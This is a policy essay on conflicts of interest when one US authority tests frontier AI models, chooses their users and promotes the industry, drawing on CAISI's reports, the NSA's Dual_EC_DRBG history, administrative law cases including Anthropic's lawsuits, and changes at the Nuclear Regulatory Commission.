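The classified cyber benchmark is harder to assess, but CAISI's public scores show how much the choice of test can matter. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to build an attack from a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%. On a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Mythos Preview 66% and Opus 4.8 48%.

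If the threshold for special handling were 50%, only Mythos Preview would meet it on ExploitBench. On the puzzles, GPT-5.5 would also meet it, and lowering the threshold to 45% would add Opus 4.8. An official who wanted to spare or burden a particular company could do so by choosing the test, even if every score were accurate.

No public evidence shows that promotion or control of access has distorted an evaluation, but outsiders can't check. The Trump administration still hasn't published its August framework for AI testing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration also declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a public records lawsuit.

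### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could continue testing internally. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which doesn't explain the pause.

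Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help American researchers, and that reports on DeepSeek's weaknesses help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. So someone who promotes American AI can want CAISI to publish more, at least about competitors' models.

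CAISI soon published again about Chinese competitors. NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad. Officials either made an exception for Chinese models or quietly relaxed the pause.

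Promotional bias would lead an evaluator to publish rivals' weaknesses and keep quiet about American ones, but this pattern also has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and test how well it hacks, whereas a report on an unreleased American model could expose a company's secrets or a flaw in its safeguards. That risk justifies withholding the details of an attack, but it is a weak reason to withhold scores, since the GLM-5.2 report included hacking scores for Mythos Preview with its outer safeguards off.

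Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing a web page about its testing agreements with developers. He also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on censorship in Chinese models. In December it had reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

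The findings CAISI published on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May already included nothing on censorship, so the June pause can't fully explain the lack of such findings. Promotion is not a good explanation either, because evidence of Chinese censorship helps to sell American models.

### How much developers tell the testers

People tell less to an agency that can punish them. In the 1970s, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976.

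AI developers have had reasons for similar distrust. In June, a report about one bypass led to export controls on two Anthropic models within a day. Gizmodo reported that earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". In May, Axios reported that the government had renegotiated its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives. A company that gives CAISI a model is therefore dealing with a tester that is also a promoter and possibly an opponent.

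Yet Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have stopped cooperating with CAISI. The GLM-5.2 report, dated eight days after the ban ended, includes results from versions of their models with the outer safeguards disabled, which CAISI could hardly have obtained without the companies' help. CAISI may have run some of those tests before the ban, though. The safety documents that credit British testers with finding vulnerabilities and CAISI with none are also weak evidence, since the British institute has far more staff. The June ban could still have made companies less candid about weaknesses that no tester had asked about, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

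### The NSA and Dual_EC_DRBG

The National Security Agency has a different pair of duties, protecting American government systems and breaking into foreign ones. Under the Federal Register text of the executive order, the agency's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and may also rule on each model.

The best-known evidence that these duties can conflict comes from a 2006 NIST standard for generating random numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. The standard contained four generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a type of curve where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator uses a secret number *s* to make its output from the point *sQ* and its next secret number from the point *sP*.

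Someone who chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*, can multiply the output point *sQ* by *d* to get *dsQ* = *sP*. This reveals the next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. Emails NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked about the origin of *Q* in 2004. A colleague on the project answered that the NSA had rejected another way of generating *Q*, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In September 2013 the New York Times, using documents Edward Snowden had leaked, reported that the NSA had written the standard and become its sole editor. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014.

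The NSA has never confirmed that it had *d*, but a weak standard endangers everyone who uses it. In 2012 hackers replaced the *Q* in firewalls made by Juniper Networks with their own point, which would have let them read traffic that customers thought was private.

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama advised moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency within the Pentagon. It also recommended that the government stop undermining encryption standards. Obama didn't order the split, and in 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates. The agency argued that people who break into systems know best how to protect them. In 2019 it created a new cybersecurity directorate but kept it inside the NSA.

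That argument has a precedent in the Data Encryption Standard, which the NSA helped to revise in the 1970s. Critics suspected a back door. Around 1990, outside researchers discovered a new way of attacking such ciphers, and it turned out that the designers had already strengthened the standard against it. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. The agency's duties to protect communications and to intercept them had affected the same standard in opposite ways.

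The NSA's offensive work gives it a reason to be strict about AI. A low threshold for covering models could bring the agency more hacking tools sooner, because the government can get covered models before the trusted partners do. The agency may also prefer a short list of partners, because each new partner might repair a flaw that the NSA uses for spying. It has the same conflict when the Treasury consults it about the clearinghouse for software flaws.

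There is no public evidence that the agency has acted on these incentives, and the order allows for limits on how the government may use a developer's model. If those limits rule out spying, the first incentive mostly disappears, but outsiders don't know what the limits are. Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the whole design, but independent researchers can't examine a classified benchmark in the same way.

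### Data that would reveal bias

No American official is publicly known to have falsified the result of an AI evaluation. For CAISI, this is some evidence that it hasn't happened, since people inside the government told reporters a great deal about the June quarrels and nobody reported an altered score. It is much weaker evidence when the benchmark is secret, because an agency can withhold information for years. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its updated accident figures from the public for eight years.

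The June ban is also evidence against the simple view that promoters water down findings to help American companies, since it cost one of those companies sales. But officials apparently ignored an evaluation in that case, and if they can do that, they don't need to distort it.

Blind re-testing would give better evidence. An outside laboratory could repeat the government's tests without seeing the original scores, and its graders could read the answers with the developers' names removed. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for outside assessors would provide suitable laboratories. A small difference between the official and repeated scores would be weak evidence of bias, since a model's score can vary between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later, perhaps because of different settings. Bias would be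 more likely if the official errors consistently favoured American models. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of at least 9 in 10 comparisons favouring the American side would be about 1%.

The government could also fix its threshold before a model arrives. If the figure has to stay secret, officials could combine it with a long random number and publish a digital fingerprint of the result. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the threshold, but once officials released both numbers, anyone could confirm that the threshold hadn't changed. This would expose somebody who raised it from 50 to 70 for a favoured company, but not somebody who chose a convenient benchmark at the start, so the fingerprint should cover the test questions too.

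To detect selective publication, outsiders would need a register of every test the government starts, with the model, the date and whether a report followed. They can count CAISI's reports on Chinese models, but they don't know how many results for American models were not published, or what those results were. A list of covered models would help show whether companies that had quarrelled with the White House got stricter treatment than others with similar scores.

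British tests of American models could provide another check, as long as the two institutes worked separately. A joint assessment like the one of Kimi K3 can't show whether they would have reached different conclusions on their own. The institutes also share some tools, including the British institute's Inspect software, so both could make the same mistake. And the comparison depends partly on the White House, which in September asked developers to withhold new models from the British.

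## What the law on separation of functions requires

American law bars some officials from deciding cases they have investigated, but only in certain formal hearings, and nobody holds such a hearing before choosing a frontier model's first users. A company that the government shuts out can sometimes invoke its constitutional right to due process, which usually entitles it to notice and a chance to reply but not to a different decision-maker.

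### Prosecutors and judges in the 1930s

In the 1930s Congress created or strengthened agencies to police stock markets, labour relations and broadcasting, and let many of them both bring charges and decide the cases. President Roosevelt's Committee on Administrative Management complained in 1937 that this made the same people prosecutor and judge. It called the independent commissions a headless "fourth branch" of government. Strauss argues in *The Place of Agencies in Government* that, below the top of government, it is more useful to ask how an agency separates its functions and who checks it than which branch it belongs to.

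In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Supreme Court threw out an order by the Agriculture Secretary that set the maximum fees livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. Officials who had argued for lower fees had drafted the findings and discussed them with the Secretary in private, and the agents had no chance to respond to the findings before he signed the order.

The American Bar Association backed a bill for much wider court review of agencies, which Roosevelt vetoed in 1940. In January 1941 the Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure, led by Dean Acheson, proposed milder reforms. The committee accepted that a person who has "buried himself in one side of an issue" can't then judge it dispassionately. But the majority didn't want to move the judging to separate agencies, because two bodies would then share responsibility for one policy. They wanted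 instead to protect the officials who heard cases from the investigators and prosecutors in the same agency. Three members wanted Congress to go further and write a code of procedure for all agencies.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which President Truman signed in June 1946, was a compromise. Agencies could still both prosecute and judge cases, but in formal cases they had to assign the two jobs to different staff.

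### Section 554(d)

The main rule is section 554(d) of title 5 of the US Code. Suppose Congress required a formal hearing before the government could take a frontier model away from a bank that had misused it. An investigator gathers the evidence, a government lawyer argues the case, and an administrative law judge hears both sides. The judge may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency, and may not privately consult anybody about a disputed fact. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, also bars the investigator and the lawyer from advising on the decision in that case or "a factually related case", except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings.

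In *When the Curtain Falls* (1981), law professor Michael Asimow examined the reasons for separating functions. Someone who has worked to win a case finds it hard to weigh the evidence neutrally, and may pass the decision-maker facts that the other side has never seen. The losing side will also doubt the result. But an agency may have only a few people who understand a technical case, and a strict rule can cut the decision-maker off from all of them. That is a good reason to exclude only those who took a side and let other experts advise.

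Section 554(d) has an exception for applications for initial licences. Shulman's *Separation of Functions in Formal Licensing Adjudications* distinguishes accusatory cases from non-accusatory ones. A first application is usually non-accusatory, and the agency needs its engineers' advice to decide it. Section 557, as published on GovInfo, relaxes the procedure further for initial licences. One of the agency's "responsible employees" can recommend a decision in place of the official who heard the evidence, and the agency can skip the recommendation if it finds that it can't otherwise do its work in time.

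If a place on the trusted-partner list counts as a licence at all, it is an initial licence. So even under a statute that required formal hearings, the people who tested a model could probably help decide who gets access to it. The separation-of-functions rule would apply more fully if the government tried to take access away from a company that already had it.

Another exception lets the heads of an agency approve a charge and later rule on it. Asimow (2023) calls the approval "greenlighting" and sets out the case against letting agency heads do it. Congress removed the problem at the National Labor Relations Board in 1947 by giving the decision to prosecute to a general counsel whom the board doesn't control. Elsewhere the exception often survives, and it matters for AI because the most important decisions so far have come from cabinet secretaries.

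### Wong Yang Sung and Withrow

Wong Yang Sung was a Chinese seaman who overstayed his shore leave. The immigration inspector who heard his deportation case had not investigated it, but inspectors regularly investigated other people's cases. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court held that Congress had meant the APA to stop agencies from combining investigating and judging in this way. The immigration service thought the APA did not apply because no statute required a deportation hearing, but the Court held that it applied because the Constitution required one.

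Congress exempted deportation from these rules within eight months. In 1955 the Court let the government keep using hearing officers who worked under enforcement officials. Congress can therefore largely undo this kind of separation by statute. Lower courts have also been reluctant to extend the 1950 decision to other fields.

*Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) addressed whether the Constitution allows one body to both investigate and judge a case. Wisconsin's medical board investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be judging charges it had investigated. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that judges should presume officials to be honest, and that a challenger must show that combining the roles creates too great a risk of actual bias or prejudgment, given ordinary human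 weakness. *Separation of Functions* (1984), an article about the lawyers at the federal energy regulator, likewise concludes that due process allows one agency to investigate, prosecute and judge, and adds that the restrictions on staff below the agency's heads come from Congress.

### What counts as bias

A challenger can win by showing that the decision-maker has money at stake. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board consisted entirely of optometrists in private practice, and it brought charges against optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. The board's members stood to gain customers if the charges succeeded, so the Supreme Court held that they could not hear the case.

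Prejudgment is harder to prove, because officials are allowed to have strong views on policy. In 1948 the Court let the Federal Trade Commission rule on a pricing system in the cement industry, although the commissioners had already said publicly that such systems were illegal. An appeals court set the test in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), after the Commission's chairman gave a speech that seemed to condemn the advertising in a case he was about to decide. The test is whether a disinterested observer could conclude that the official has already judged the facts of the particular case. An official who said in a speech that start-ups have poor security would pass this test, but one who said that a start-up with a pending application would leak the model might fail it.

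None of this forbids an agency from promoting the industry it regulates. The Supreme Court upheld the Fermi permit in 1961 even though the statute that let the Atomic Energy Commission issue it also told the agency to encourage nuclear power. *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972) is the due process decision that comes closest to condemning a dual mandate. An Ohio mayor tried traffic cases, and the fines and fees from his court supplied more than a third of the village's income. The Court held that he was not the neutral judge a motorist was entitled to, because he was responsible for the village's finances, even though he kept none of the money.

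It would be a stretch to argue that an authority responsible for American leadership in AI has a similar stake in each release, because the industry's growth isn't the authority's own revenue. The argument would be stronger against an agency that took a share of sales, as the government arranged to do with Nvidia's H20 chips. Without such an arrangement, Congress could lawfully give one authority all three jobs, so anyone who objects to the dual mandate would need to persuade Congress.

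### A start-up left off the list

In the invented example, suppose the NSA determines that the model is covered, and the start-up that competes with the developer wants one of the first 20 places. The NSA official who ran the tests tells colleagues that the start-up's security is poor, then helps the developer draw up the partner list, which omits the start-up without explanation.

This looks like the combination that the 1941 committee disliked, but the start-up would have a weak case. Section 554 applies only if a statute requires a decision on the record after a hearing, and the partner programme rests on an executive order. Even if Congress did require hearings, the start-up would face other exemptions. One exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which probably include much of what the NSA does but are less likely to include the Treasury's work with hospitals and banks. Another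 exempts decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. A rule that treated every model scoring above 50 as covered might therefore never require a hearing, even if people disagreed about the test.

The start-up would then turn to due process, which protects only life, liberty and property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a university did not renew a teacher's one-year contract, and the Supreme Court held that a person has a property interest in a benefit only if they have a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a desire for it. The executive order has no criteria for partners, so the start-up can't show that it met them. Criteria of the kind Liu proposed could give qualified applicants a stronger claim if the government promised a place to everyone who met them. That possibility also gives a cautious government lawyer a reason to keep the criteria vague.

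A damaged reputation can count as a loss of liberty only if something else comes with it. Two August 2026 decisions by Judge Garcia of the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) show how much the outcome depends on what that is. The Pentagon had put the drone maker DJI and the sensor maker Hesai on its list of "Chinese military companies" without advance notice. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), DJI argued only that the label had largely shut it out of its trade. The claim failed because DJI had lost some customers but still held about 90% of the world consumer market.

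Garcia's opinion in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) came four days later. Hesai pointed out that companies on the list automatically become ineligible for certain government contracts, and it won. It didn't have to name a contract it wanted, because losing the right to be considered was enough. DJI had lost the same right but had not relied on that loss in its appeal.

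Officials haven't given the start-up a public label or formally barred it from competing for anything. Its position would be much closer to Hesai's if they announced that it was a security risk and made it ineligible for early access to all covered models. The French telephone company's position would be weaker than either, since a foreign company with no property or presence in the United States generally can't claim due process there.

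It may also be unclear whether anyone has made a final decision. A court will normally review an agency's action only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The government could say that the start-up may still get the model next month, or that the developer chose the partners and officials only gave advice. The NSA's determination about the model is probably final for the developer, but it doesn't decide who may have the model.

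Finally, the start-up needs legal grounds to sue. Section 5 of the executive order rules out claims based on the order, but a president can't cancel rights that come from the Constitution or the APA. The APA lets people challenge agency action, except where Congress has left a matter entirely to an agency's discretion. Because of that exception, a former CIA employee in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) could not challenge his dismissal under the APA, but he could still bring constitutional claims. A court might treat the choice of partners the same way, allowing constitutional claims but not APA ones.

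Whether the start-up could sue under the APA also depends on who chose the partners. If the Treasury did, the start-up would at least have an agency to sue. If the president approved the list personally, the APA wouldn't apply, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the act. If White House staff approved it, lawyers would first have to argue about whether their office was an agency. Accounts of the White House's role conflict, so a company might not know whom to sue.

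Even without a formal hearing, the start-up may have a modest right under section 555(e) of the APA, which requires an agency that denies a written request in a proceeding to give prompt notice and briefly state its grounds. But "insufficient security" could be enough of an explanation, and section 555(e) wouldn't entitle the start-up to learn that the person who decided its request had also been its critic.

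### Ralls and the unclassified evidence

A company with a protected interest can demand much more, even in a national security case. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases, objected. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell, but neither he nor CFIUS explained what the danger was.

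In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had owned the projects under state law and so had a property interest to protect. The government had to tell Ralls about the proposed action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Ralls had no right to the classified evidence, and the court did not review the president's judgment about the danger. The parties later settled.

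Judge Garcia relied on *Ralls* in Hesai's case and held that this process must normally come before the decision. The Pentagon had argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to China. Garcia wanted specific reasons to expect that of Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was watching it. He also refused to assume that a reply from Hesai would have made no difference.

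If the start-up had a protected interest, *Ralls* would entitle it to an unclassified assessment of its security, but not to the NSA's benchmark. That would suit the start-up quite well, because it can argue that its computers are secure without seeing the benchmark. A developer trying to show that its model wasn't dangerous enough to be covered would be much worse off, because the evidence it most needed would be secret.

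### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had stronger claims than the start-up, and it has won in one court and lost in another. On 24 February 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its contractual limits on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, while Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The War Department then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits.

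In the first ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal., 27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to reply beforehand, and had retaliated against the company for its criticism. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic can't access its models once the department has installed them, and the government in the end offered no evidence that it could. If Anthropic had been given a chance to reply, the mistake would probably have come out before the ban instead of six months after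 it.

Michael had also spent about three months negotiating the contract with Anthropic's chief executive. He then wrote the only analysis of whether the company was dangerous, and he now sits on the Super Intelligence Force. Section 554(d) might not have excluded him even from a formal case, because negotiating a contract isn't clearly investigating or prosecuting. But he had certainly been deeply involved in one side of the issue. Lin's due process ruling was based on the lack of notice and did not address his two roles.

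On 25 September the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which normally requires notice before an exclusion but lets an agency head postpone it for an urgent national security interest. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving it a fair chance to contest them. He also found ample support for the department's concern, because Claude's built-in restrictions had prevented it from doing some tasks government users wanted.

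The court had already refused in April to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a conflict. A court would probably give an excluded start-up the same answer.

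Both disputes continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different reading. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the court would grant it, because the full court had reversed three such panel rulings for the executive since 2018.

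Because the rulings concern different statutes, both could survive. Lin and the panel disagree mainly about urgency. Lin found no urgency, partly because the department tests every new model before installing it and had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic. If the panel's more deferential approach prevails, a department that calls its decision urgent will often be able to act first and explain afterwards. With a frontier model, the wait for an explanation could take up most of the weeks when early access is valuable.

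Export controls give a company even less procedural protection. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the APA's rules on both hearings and court review. If the June ban on foreign users rested on that Act, as controls on technology normally do, Anthropic could not have used the APA to challenge it as arbitrary, though courts can usually still hear constitutional claims. The Act does require a formal hearing under section 554 before the government fines a company for breaking the controls, so a company facing a fine gets more procedure than one that the Commerce Secretary orders to cut off every foreign user.

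### Safeguards an agency could adopt

The law normally requires the government to give a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before it takes the company's property, or before it gives the company a damaging official label and bars it from contracts. In urgent cases, these steps can come later. But the law allows one authority to test models, choose their users and promote the industry. It also allows officials to leave a company off a list with little or no explanation.

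In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about a reactor licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, the Supreme Court held that agencies may add procedures Congress didn't require, but that judges generally can't force them to. In 2016 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that studies procedure, recommended separation of functions, limits on private contacts and written decisions for many hearings that section 554 doesn't cover. Asimow wrote the study behind the recommendation.

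The simplest change would be to have separate staff evaluate the models and decide who may use them. The NRC's *Separation of functions* rule, which covers cases of fraud against the agency, could serve as a model. Under that rule, anyone who takes part in "investigating, preparing, or presenting" a case may not judge it or advise on the decision, except as a witness or representative in public proceedings. In the example, the NSA official could give the selection panel a written report and answer questions about it, but would not help choose the 20 partners.

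The drawback is that the panel might not understand the report. NRC (1980), a letter from the agency's chairman to a Senate subcommittee, shows that five years after the breakup of the AEC, the new regulator was still working out how its staff should communicate with its commissioners. In AI, the same few experts may have worked on every test, so it would be sensible to exclude only those who had taken a side on a particular company.

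Giving written reasons would be less burdensome. If officials wrote a page explaining which criterion the start-up failed and what it could do about it, the company could fix the problem or point out a mistake. Officials could put anything classified in an annex. They would also have to settle on criteria first, which might be the main benefit.

A public log of outside contacts would make lobbying easier to detect. Section 557(d) already requires officials in formal cases to put improper private approaches on the public record. In June, Amazon's chief executive took the complaint about Fable 5 to White House officials, and the public learned of it from the press. A log would also show whether the developer had asked officials to deny a rival access to the model. The order lets a developer help decide whether a competitor gets access, which comes close to the problem in *Gibson v. Berryhill*.

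An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision. For example, when the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a pilot's licence, the pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. If the suspension takes effect immediately as an emergency, the pilot can also ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board must answer within five days. Congress had to create that system, but the Treasury could send appeals about trusted partners to an official in another bureau now, without new legislation, and set a similar deadline.

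These promises would protect companies much more in a published regulation than in a memo. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation complained that the attorney general had sent the immigration appeals board a list of people he wanted deported, including Accardi. The regulations required the board to use its own judgment. The Supreme Court held that the attorney general could change those regulations, but could not dictate the board's decisions while they remained in force. A White House that wanted a particular company on or off the partner list would face the same obstacle if the appeal rules were in a regulation. Because the August framework is secret, an excluded company can't tell whether it contains any rules the government must follow.

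## Whether a separated agency stays independent

Since 2025 the Trump administration has replaced leaders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shrunk its staff and claimed the power to overrule its decisions. The 1974 law that separated the NRC from the government's reactor developers is still in force, but it has not prevented any of these actions.

### The NRC in 2025 and 2026

Congress made the first change through the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024 with bipartisan support. The act required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that its work "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. This falls short of a duty to promote nuclear energy, since a regulator can avoid unnecessary rules without trying to increase the number of reactors.

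In February 2025, President Trump went further with an executive order requiring independent agencies to send their significant draft rules to a White House office for review. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that the public now sees an NRC draft only after that office has agreed to it, and that the president settles any disagreement between the office and the NRC. One person who knew of their communications said the office wanted "no daylight between the White House and the NRC".

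On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. He also told the NRC to weigh nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. That instruction comes close to restoring the Atomic Energy Commission's old duty to encourage the industry. According to ProPublica, nuclear company leaders saw drafts of that spring's nuclear orders and could suggest edits.

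Three weeks later, the White House dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email. By statute, a president could remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House said organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. That September, the two remaining Democrats told a Senate committee that they too might be fired if they crossed Trump, including over safety rules.

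The Energy Department, which inherited the old Commission's work on developing reactors, also gained influence inside the NRC. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, joined the steering committee for the NRC's overhaul, as did the NRC's new general counsel, who had just come from the department. Cohen told colleagues at a 2025 meeting to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records reviewed by ProPublica.

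An official's boast doesn't prove control over the NRC, and two Energy Department officials told Camacho that the administration's main representative there had not told commissioners how to vote on particular items. But three current officials said the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House.

Some reactor approvals have also moved to the Energy Department. It could already authorise reactors for its own purposes, and in 2025 Trump had it start a programme for private companies to test new designs. Suppose a start-up builds a small reactor under this programme. The department assigns a team to help the company through the bureaucracy and also decides whether the test is safe. The company then applies to the NRC for a commercial licence. Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC should look only at the new risks of commercial use and not revisit those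 the department has already addressed. If the department accepted a weak argument about how the fuel behaves when it overheats, the NRC might never examine it.

Radiation rules show how a promoter can influence a safety standard. For decades, operators had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it was under the legal limit. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright dropped this principle for his department's own sites. In a memo he signed, he cited advancing the department's discussions with the NRC as a reason. In July the NRC proposed removing the principle from its rules too. Executive Order 14300 had already told the NRC to reconsider it, so the department was not the only influence. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings under the order and asked whether anyone had assessed their combined effect on safety.

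Meanwhile, ProPublica counted 443 departures from the NRC and 57 arrivals between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. Nearly 350 people had joined in Biden's last year. The losses were especially heavy in the teams that handle reactor and materials safety, and among staff with at least ten years' experience. The agency's lawyers withdrew from one licensing hearing, citing limited resources. The judge said that had not happened in more than 20 years.

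The administration therefore did not need to repeal anything. It added promotion to the regulator's considerations, put the promoter's staff on the committee rewriting the rules, and made clear that commissioners could lose their jobs.

### Was the old NRC too cautious?

Many supporters of nuclear power think that the NRC badly needed to change. American companies have completed only three reactors in 25 years. The NRC wrote its rules for very large reactors, and some of them make little sense for small ones. For example, a fence of a certain height does little for a buried reactor, and a cluster of automated reactors may not need a fixed number of operators for each. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million on its first application. The NRC also bills applicants by the hour, so they pay more when a review is slow.

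Excessive caution in approving nuclear reactors can kill people too. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *Electricity generation and health* (2007) that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 25 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, and from gas plants about 3. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so at those rates it would prevent roughly 200 deaths a year if it replaced coal and about 24 if it replaced gas. Nobody blames a regulator for the deaths that an unapproved reactor would have prevented, and gatekeepers usually escape blame for this kind of harm.

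It is less clear that the NRC was the main reason for high costs. It licensed the two newest reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, about four years after the application. Building them took more than a decade, partly because the builders started before finishing the detailed design, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes over half of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour. Safety rules only partly explain why containment buildings became more expensive. According to Camacho, safety advocates blame the shortage of new plants on cheap natural gas and a lack of financing, among other things.

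Licensing had also started to speed up before Trump's order.

| Review | Application | Approval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale's first design | End of December 2016 | End of August 2020 | 44 months |
| Kairos Power's Hermes test reactor | September 2021 | December 2023 | 27 months |
| NuScale's revised design | Start of January 2023 | End of May 2025 | 29 months |
| Kairos Power's Hermes 2 | July 2023 | November 2024 | 16 months |
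| TerraPower's plant in Wyoming | End of March 2024 | Start of March 2026 | 23 months |

Some of these reviews were easier than others, because NuScale's second design built on its first and Hermes 2 reused much of the work on Hermes. Only the TerraPower review ran for long under the new order. The order may have helped there, since the NRC finished the technical part in 18 months instead of the planned 27.

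White House review, however, has slowed some of the NRC's work. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it was still under review the following February. Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants faster licensing, complained that the administration was adding its own hurdles while giving experts and the industry less chance to comment. She told ProPublica she would like the White House to give back some of the NRC's independence. Pro-nuclear groups like hers fear that the public will not trust reactors approved by a regulator that takes orders from the White House.

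Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman of the NRC in January 2026, denies that speed has compromised safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June (Acharya, 2026). The phrase closely follows the NRC's 1991 statement of principles, under which the agency should seek facts and opinions openly from companies and the public. Seeking views openly differs from negotiating a draft rule privately with the White House.

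Stephen Burns, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, takes a position between the two. He called it a "good thing" that new guidance lets NRC staff observe a developer's work with the Energy Department and ask questions early, which could shorten a later review without weakening it. But he said White House review had made the agency less transparent. He thinks the real test will be whether the NRC uses its own judgment when it considers a reactor that the department has already approved.

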